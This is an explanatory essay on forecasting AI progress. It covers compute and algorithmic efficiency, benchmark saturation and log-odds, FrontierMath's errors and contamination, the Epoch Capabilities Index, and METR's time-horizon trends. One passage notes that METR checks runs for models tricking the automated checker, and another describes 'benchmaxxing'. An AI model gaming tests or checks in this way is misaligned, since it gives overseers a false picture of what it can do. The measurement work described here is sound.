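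They then took OpenAI's own projection of its spending, which follows the past trend until about 2028 and slows afterwards. In this scenario, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the wait falls in the slow period. The delays also grow if each extra unit of compute helps less than the last. In a version of the model that allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success grew from two years to seven.

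Under this rule, suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows by a factor of 5 a year. If compute could grow only as fast as chip sales, by a factor of 2.5 a year, the doubling time would lengthen to about 12 months. At a factor of 1.8, the growth rate without outside money, it would be about 19 months.

These numbers depend on the claim that compute causes the growth, which the historical record cannot establish. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both rose along nearly straight lines on a logarithmic chart from 2018 to 2025. Two steady exponentials fit each other whether or not one causes the other, as with Wright's law and Moore's law. Whitfill and colleagues sought better evidence from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but share a training method. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute,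 time horizon rose at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat at the top of the range. Because the method was fixed, this result supports the first equation but does not test the second, in which compute drives the improvement in methods.

The second equation also assumes that progress is limited by experiments, not by the number of researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so the assumption makes little difference while staff numbers grow at their usual pace. Their forecast excludes the possibility that AI does the research and better methods alone keep progress accelerating. A shortage of chips or money would then delay AI much less than they forecast.

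## Algorithmic efficiency: doing the same with less compute

A shortage of chips would matter less if developers could get more out of the chips they had. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers can count chips, but they have to infer the value of better methods from what the resulting models can do.

### Two ways to state the gain

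On a chart of performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, models of different sizes trained by the same method form a rising line. A better method gives a line above and to the left of the old one.

The horizontal distance between the lines shows the compute saved for the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example from image recognition, in which Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that developers in 2019 could match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, with 44 times less compute. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 1.7 a year.

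The upward distance is how much the result improves for the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model. They took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU.

The same improvement can look large or small depending on how it is defined. If the scaling exponent is 0.05, a method that needs three times less compute for a given loss lowers the reducible error by only 5% at the same compute. A single number describes the improvement only if the two methods' scaling lines are parallel. Otherwise, the gain depends on where along the lines the researcher measures it.

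### Estimating progress as a leftover

Economists measure the growth of national output, subtract what extra labour and capital can explain, and call the remainder growth in total factor productivity, or the Solow residual. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in the same way, as the growth in capability that extra compute does not explain. This remainder reflects better methods, but also anything the researcher mismeasured or left out.

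The standard equation is

effective compute = A · C

where C is training compute and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Suppose C grows 5 times a year and A grows 3 times. After two years C is 25 times larger and A is 9, so effective compute is 225 times larger. A developer using the base-year method would need 225 times the original compute to train an equally good model. With an exponent of 0.05, the reducible error falls by 24%, compared with 15% from the extra compute alone.

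To run this calculation backwards, a researcher needs to know how much capability extra compute buys when the method stays the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k from three generations of Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, which is how much capability would rise with compute held constant. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

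This estimate is very sensitive to k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models yield k = 0.20 and a gain of 4x per year, while the Llama 3.1 models yield k = 0.12 and a gain of 20x per year. Each value comes from only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much. Their full range is 1x to 50x per year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated, from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. Most later work starts from this estimate. The study's statistical model made efficiency depend only on the date, which implies that every developer has equally good methods at any moment. Ho, the study's lead author, now calls this assumption clearly false. He reports Parker Whitfill's argument that efficiency could be growing up to nine times more slowly than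 estimated. Compute also rose over time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the date, as with production and time in Wright's law.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by a team that Gundlach also led, applies the leftover method to the price of using models. It follows open-weight models, which anyone can download, because competition between sellers keeps profit margins low. After removing the fall in hardware prices, it attributes a roughly threefold price decline each year to better algorithms.

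The table gives the main estimates as yearly factors. Its ranges for the 2024 study, the prices and the time-horizon estimate come from the intervals that Tadepalli (2026) collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Source | What became cheaper | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
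| Ho and colleagues | Training to a fixed capability score | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training to a fixed time horizon | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Using a model with a fixed benchmark score | 3 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |

Other estimates are far from the central figures. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's best guess for all of training, including the stages after pretraining, is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post from December 2025, gives its estimate in its title. Some of the spread comes from small samples. Ho notes that fitting a line to the few models that reach a given score has produced rates as absurd as 30,000 times a year.

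### Estimates that agree but measure different things

Three well-known estimates give similar halving times. The 2024 study found about 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, which is a halving time of 6 months. The price study's factor of 3 a year is a halving time of 7½ months. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that these are three different quantities and that their agreement is no evidence for any of them.

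He thinks the first is largely an artefact. Suppose a new method is N times more efficient than the old one at the compute available in 2018, and 10N times at the larger compute of 2025. Developers who adopt it in 2018 and then only buy more chips will appear to make another tenfold of algorithmic progress by 2025, although their algorithms have not changed.

He suspects that Amodei's figure includes some double counting. If a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use might fall from 60% to 40%. Engineers who bring it back to 60% have made a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider who assumed the usual 60% when counting the extra chips has already included that improvement.

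The price estimate seems right to him, but he attributes most of the trend to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model is cheap to use, but its price trend does not measure how much compute the larger one took to train.

Byrnes's argument about prices is the most convincing of his three. The one about Amodei is a guess at what Amodei meant, and Byrnes acknowledges that he has no experience of training language models. Other researchers treat the agreement between estimates as evidence. Ho doubts it is a coincidence that different approaches all find efficiency improving several-fold a year, and Tadepalli averages the price estimate with three estimates from training. Agreement is useful when the estimates measure the same quantity and are wrong for different reasons. But the price and training estimates measure different quantities, and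 the training estimates share the assumption that better methods help equally at every scale.

As a rough check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing. That cost was about $43,000 in 2019, so it fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every 9 months. He suggests that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6, better data 8, engineering tuned to the hardware 2.5, and better learning algorithms only 5. These factors are plausible guesses, not measurements, but they show how the total cost could fall quickly even if learning algorithms improved slowly.

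### Better data

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress left over after subtracting compute, because much of it comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a published training recipe and a public text dataset for each stage from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses measured on different datasets can't be compared.

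At the largest scale, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold (1.57-fold per year), far less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern among improvements to the model itself, where the separate gains multiplied to 21.7 but the combined gain was only 7.9. Multiplying the improvements listed in research papers would therefore overstate progress.

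The experiment used far less compute than frontier models do, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text too. Most of the newer collections are also better selections from the same web crawl. Filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much, so this source of progress should slow unless developers find or generate new data.

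### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues also examined whether the size of an improvement depends on compute. They compared today's Transformer, the network design most chatbots use, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. They trained small versions of both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters.

The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its scaling exponent is larger, so its advantage grows with scale. If the old method has exponent α and the new one has a larger exponent α′, the compute saved grows as

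C^(1 − α/α′)

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year. This implies that the advantage scales roughly as C^0.35, where C is compute, so ten times the compute would make it about 2.2 times larger.

Most of the other improvements the team studied did not depend strongly on scale. When the team removed four refinements that researchers had added to the Transformer since 2017, the line shifted but its slope barely changed. The only other change that depended strongly on scale was the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and training text. Its advantage grows because the earlier advice becomes less accurate as models get bigger.

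They then extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change, 2012–2023 | Compute saved | Share of the total gain (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 times | 100% |

The 2024 study estimated the total gain over the same years at 22,000 times. The unexplained factor of 6.5 could come from better data or from many small innovations that the experiments did not cover. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100 times, even after adding other researchers' estimates for data and text processing.

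The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the lines by five orders of magnitude, and a small error in either exponent would change the totals considerably. Tadepalli quotes a factor of 6,930 from the same research, about double the figure above. Researchers have also spent years tuning large Transformers but very little time tuning large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

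### Why the standard equation fails

If gains depend on scale, A is not a separate quantity that multiplies compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider the standard model misspecified for this reason. In their notation capability itself equals A · C, so researchers calculate A by dividing capability by compute. As an extreme alternative, they propose

capability = min(A, C) · C

Here, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose researchers have already found algorithms worth A = 1,000 and then discover nothing more while compute grows.

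| Compute C | Capability | Measured efficiency (capability ÷ C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

Measured efficiency rises a hundredfold without any new ideas, then stops rising. If compute had stayed at 100, no improvement in algorithms would have raised capability above 10,000.

Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Ever larger Transformers that all use the same improvement, a design called mixture of experts, gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with the LSTM. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, they stay about twice as efficient, so their measured growth is zero.

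This can lead forecasters to count the same gain twice. Suppose that compute grows 5-fold a year for four years, or 625-fold in total, and that algorithms don't improve. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still grow about 1.75-fold a year, or 9-fold in total, so effective compute would seem to have grown about 5,800-fold. A forecaster who put that number into the Transformer's scaling law would overstate compute 9-fold, because the law already includes the advantage.

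### What happens if compute growth slows

The trend in algorithmic efficiency therefore depends partly on the trend in compute. With the exponent of 0.35, the scale-dependent part of the gain falls from 1.75 times a year when compute grows fivefold to 1.37 times when it grows 2.5-fold, the recent growth rate of chip sales. If compute stopped growing, this part of the gain would stop too.

Slower compute growth would also make new methods harder to find. A method that helps only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, and developers may discard it. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments need compute, but they model an improvement as equally valuable at every scale, which leaves out methods that help only at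 large scale.

There are two reasons to expect a milder slowdown. First, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. With a fixed compute budget, they would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do now. Second, Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he attributes the improvement mainly to better data.

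Small-scale experiments give some idea of how fast efficiency might keep improving without more compute. Model improvements that help equally at every scale multiplied efficiency by only about 1.09 a year from 2012 to 2023, while the figure was 1.57 in the experiment that included better data. Neither figure covers reinforcement learning or other training after pretraining, where developers have recently made large gains, so the true rate could be higher.

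### Many small gains or a few large ones

Amodei describes a mixture of frequent gains of about 1.2 times, occasional gains of about 2 times and rare gains of about 10 times, so progress should be less steady than if it came only from many small improvements. Because gains multiply, one tenfold gain is equivalent to 12 or 13 of the small ones. A year with four small gains and one medium one would bring a factor of about 4, and adding a tenfold gain would raise that to about 40. The average growth rate could still stay the same for decades, but a record of five or ten years would be too short to estimate it well.

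Gundlach and colleagues find that two changes produced 88% of the efficiency gain they could explain. The measured trend still looked smooth because the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, which was rising steadily. The smooth trend is therefore not evidence that new ideas arrived steadily, and it would become irregular if compute growth did.

Their experiments stop at innovations from 2023 and leave out most improvements in data, which may come in smaller steps. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about 10 times the pretraining compute. That would make three large steps: the Transformer in 2017, the Chinchilla correction in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. Three are too few to estimate how often such steps occur, or to tell whether the next will come in one year or ten.

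## Benchmark scores and their saturation

Scaling laws and efficiency gains matter because of what the resulting models can do, which is usually measured by a percentage score on a benchmark. No score can exceed 100%, so a straight line extrapolated from rising scores always fails eventually, often within a year or two.

### Slow, sudden, stalled

A test can tell models apart only near the difficulty of its questions, because models far below that level get almost everything wrong and models far above it get almost everything right. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for designers between a thousand questions of similar difficulty, which measure a narrow range of ability precisely, and questions of very different difficulty, which cover a wide range with more noise.

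When models improve steadily, their score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. One example is OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American school mathematics contest. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 1% in March 2023 to 10% in July 2024, jumped to 73% by December 2024, and then took eight months to reach 91%. Those are gains of about 0.6, 13 and 2 points a month. Someone reading the raw scores would have seen slow progress, then a breakthrough, then a plateau.

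### Log-odds

A standard remedy is to convert the score p into odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and take the natural logarithm:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and a gain of two percentage points raises them much more near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

| Change in score | Points gained | Log-odds gained |
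|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

Going from 2% to 4% is worth almost as much as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds.

Suppose a model family starts at 2% on a benchmark and gains 2 units of log-odds every year. Its scores over the next four years are 13%, 53%, 89% and 98%. Extending the first year's gain of 11 points would predict 24% for the second year, less than half the true figure. Extending the second year's gain of 40 points would predict 132% for the fourth.

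On OTIS Mock AIME, log-odds rose by 0.15 a month in the first period, 0.64 in the second and 0.16 in the third. The plateau disappears in log-odds, since the third period was about as fast as the first. The jump in the second period remains but is smaller, at four times the first period's rate in log-odds compared with 22 times in points. Some of the jump was probably real, because the first reasoning models appeared during that period.

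Log-odds are noisy when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a test with 290 problems, solving seven instead of six raises a model's log-odds by 0.16, while solving 146 instead of 145 raises them by only 0.01.

### FrontierMath

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a test of several hundred original mathematics problems written by experts. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and a program checks the answers. The main set is called Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI later added a harder Tier 4.

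The table tracks the best scores. Those up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI's own runs, and the figure for the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The 50% comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the 87% from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the 94% from Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

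| Date | Best score | Log-odds | Log-odds if a third of the original problems were unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | −3.89 | −3.48 |
| December 2024 | 9% | −2.31 | −1.86 |
| August 2025 | 27% | −0.99 | −0.38 |
| End of 2025 | 41% | −0.38 | 0.45 |
| Early 2026 | 50% | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| June 2026 (corrected test) | 87% | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| September 2026 (corrected test) | 94% | 2.75 | 2.75 |

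The table leaves out OpenAI's well-known December 2024 result for its o3 model. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the score as about 25%. When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 released the following April, it scored 10%. A score applies to a particular version of a model tested under particular conditions, so a series that combines scores from different testers can show jumps that don't reflect improvements in the models.

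### Errors in the test

The jump from 50% to 87% in 2026 came partly from a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the test, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

In Digital Applied's comparison, the same model, GPT-5.5, scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. That is a gain of 1.6 in log-odds, or about five months of progress at the average pace in the table.

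A wrong answer key puts a ceiling below 100%. If a third of the problems reject the right answer, a perfect solver scores 67%, and dividing each score by that ceiling gives a fairer figure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes this kind of correction on another test, along with one for lucky guesses:

corrected score = (score − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate)

The last column of the table shows FrontierMath with this correction, using a guessing rate of zero and a ceiling of two thirds. Without the correction, log-odds rose by 0.26 a month up to the end of 2025 and by 0.36 a month afterwards, which looks like an acceleration. With it, they rose by 0.29 a month and then by 0.26. The ceiling is only an estimate, but the comparison shows that errors in a test can make a trend appear to change.

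Errors in benchmark problems can create a false limit on scores. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported in October 2025 that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI knew of errors in 2% of the problems, allowed for errors in 10%, and concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of that time. It later corrected or removed 42% of the problems. If most of those were unsolvable as written, models had together solved nearly every sound problem by October 2025.

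### Training on the test and towards it

Scores can also rise because test questions, or close variants of them, end up in the training data. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation to better models and to the likely presence of many test sets in training data.

FrontierMath invited this suspicion because OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the contributing mathematicians did not know of the arrangement. OpenAI can see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to all but 53, which Epoch AI holds back. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, but this is a weak check, because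 with only 53 solutions held back, the gap on Tiers 1–3 would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance.

OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had already seen these vulnerabilities, so it built a new version from ones found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on the new version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so the drops can't be attributed to prior exposure alone.

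Developers can also train for a kind of test without seeing its questions. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" when scores rise faster than the ability the test should measure. This is another case of Goodhart's law, and it leaves benchmark scores poorly isolated.

### How long tests last

GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems from 2021. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credits GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, with remarkable staying power but judges it saturated by May 2026. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in 22 months.

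Benchmarks seem to be saturating faster. Epoch AI earlier estimated that they tend to saturate within one to three years. On a podcast in May 2026, Epoch AI's host put the time at months for most tests and a year or two for very good ones. These are impressions, and the three examples above do not clearly show this time getting shorter. FrontierMath lasted about as long as GSM8K, but it needed research-level problems to do so, whereas school problems were enough in 2021.

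Benchmarks have been saturated and replaced often enough to forecast that today's will be too, but the timing is much harder to predict. When the best FrontierMath score was 50%, its makers expected saturation in a year or two, according to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, but it took about half a year. A single model release can saturate a benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, which asks models to work out unfamiliar environments, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, though OpenAI changed two general settings for the Astra run.

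Saturation also doesn't always mean the same thing outside the test. Three years after GPT-4's result on GSM8K, GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one of the benchmark's questions wrong. Astra, by contrast, was already producing new mathematics at the time it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. It helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. Yet Astra scored only 41% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work.

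The replacements are also becoming harder to compare with earlier benchmarks. Epoch AI's essay on classic benchmarks argues that a new reasoning test has to give up at least one familiar feature: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or human experts who can do better than the models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a successor from September 2026 made up of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. There is no human score to compare with a model's percentage on such a test.

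### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Psychologists faced a similar problem with examinations of unequal difficulty. Their solution, item response theory, gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the answers. In the version that Epoch AI uses for AI models, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

P = σ(a_j · (θ_i − b_j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

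- θ_i is the model's ability.
- b_j is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance.
- a_j is the question's discrimination, which sets how quickly that chance rises with ability.

Taking the log-odds of both sides gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = a_j · (θ_i − b_j), so the log-odds on any one question rise linearly with ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula but treats each benchmark as a single question. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores, which cover fewer than one in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks link models that have no benchmark in common.

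Suppose two tests both have a discrimination of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0. Model A takes only the old test and scores 50%, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 88% on the old test, which puts its ability at 2, and 12% on the new one, which puts the new test's difficulty at 4. Model C takes only the new test and scores 50%, so its ability is 4. C is therefore 4 units above A, but this comparison depends entirely on B because A and C have no test in common.

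A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The data determine only relative positions, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a value. Epoch AI refits everything when new results arrive, which can shift the values of old models, so a forecaster who extends the series next year may start from slightly different historical values.

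### What the index assumes

The ECI avoids the ceiling on a single test but relies on several assumptions, including that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that this number explained about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead estimates four abilities per model, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI.

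The index also assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the choice of curve determines how large each step in ability looks. On the standard curve, raising a score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, as does raising it from 50% to 73%, but a curve with thinner tails would give different distances and might fit equally well. The essay finds that the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. The order of the models is therefore fairly reliable, but claims that one gap is twice another are not.

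Averages lose information too. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit, even though no answer had changed. Ho and colleagues also suspect that the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have scored well on them yet. A forecast of the next few years depends most on those tests.

The mix of tests also changes over time. According to the essay, many of the benchmarks added since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models, and the newer benchmarks separate stronger models from weaker ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. If test-makers keep choosing what the newest models are good at, the index can speed up without a matching change in general ability. The essay suggests that this explains at least part of the faster growth in the ECI since 2024.

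## Time horizons and capability indices: where the trend changed

A time horizon has no maximum, so its trend won't hit a ceiling, as every trend in percentage scores eventually does. It also expresses ability in a familiar unit, hours of human work. But METR has to know how long each task takes a person, and much of the dispute about its series is over those times.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

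The method, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps.

1. METR's staff collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program must be able to check whether an attempt succeeded.
2. They pay professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average taken on a logarithmic scale.
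3. They run the AI model on each task about six times and look for runs in which it tricked the checker.
4. They fit a curve that links the model's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t.

The curve uses the same S-shaped function σ as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. A model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. With the same time horizon but β = 0.6, it reaches 80% only on tasks of about six minutes.

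A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would be quicker. Such a model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first series. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

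### The doubling time depends on where the record starts

METR's first time-horizon series had a doubling time of seven months. In January 2026, METR revised it as *Time Horizon 1.1*, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series again and gave a doubling time of 3.6 months.

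| Version and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, since 2019 | 196 days (6.5 months) | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7 times |
| January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
| November 2026, with much longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times |

If the growth rate had been constant, the starting year would have little effect on the estimated doubling time. In the January version, the estimate gets shorter with each later starting year. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes the 196-day estimate for the whole record.

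The new tasks explain some of this. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. But the old tasks show the same pattern, with doubling times of 196, 165 (since 2023) and 109 days for the three periods, so the change of tasks did not create the speed-up. The November figure of 3.6 months is inside the January interval for the period since 2023, so it is not evidence of a second change.

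### Eight curves and four measures

People can disagree about whether such a series shows a bend, a curve or noise. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared the possibilities by fitting eight shapes to each of four measures and checking how well each shape predicted data that had not been used to fit it.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant growth |
| Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | Separate a and b for each group | A jump, then a new constant rate |
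| A line with at most one bend | The fit chooses the date | Constant growth before and after the bend |
| A line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | A very gradual speed-up |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A steady speed-up |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A speed-up that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Growth that itself grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value at the date t₀ |

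The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. Because the second measure is already a logarithm, fitting an exponential to it means that the time horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted every curve to the early data (up to January 2024 for the time horizon and June 2024 for the ECI) and measured its errors on later models. It then added one data point at a time, refitting the curves each time, until it reached the end of the record. The main score was a curve's typical error on models released within six months of the last data point used. To check whether the best curve had won by luck, Epoch AI dropped data points one at a time and noted which other curves could then come first. The conclusions were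 the same across four ways of preparing the data, such as counting only record-setting models or only the largest developers' main releases.

Progress on three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. Across those three, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI's later figures for the ECI are consistent with this. The best score rose by about 6 points a year before September 2024 and has risen by about 14 points a year since.

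Progress on WeirdML showed no speedup, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a kind of setting on which developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning. But the record had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so there could be a change too small to detect.

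The test gives better evidence that the trend sped up than of what shape the speed-up took. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the two lines, but their forecasts range from steady growth at the new rate to an infinite value on a fixed date. The two lines also benefit from hindsight. Nobody could fit a line to reasoning models before the first one existed, so in mid-2024 forecasters had only the slower line, which had been fitting well.

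The split also doesn't isolate a single cause, because within a few months developers began to train models to write out reasoning, used much more reinforcement learning and spent more compute on each answer. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

### The case for a plateau

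Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, looked at the same jump and expected the faster growth not to last. They fitted a single S-shaped curve to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting models in METR's first series, up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR estimated time horizons of 86 to 109 minutes for the leading models released between April and July 2025, so the fitted ceiling must have been a little over three hours.

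Their second model splits ability into two parts that multiply:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is the ability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning. Both b and r follow S-curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. In the fit, the base model's curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

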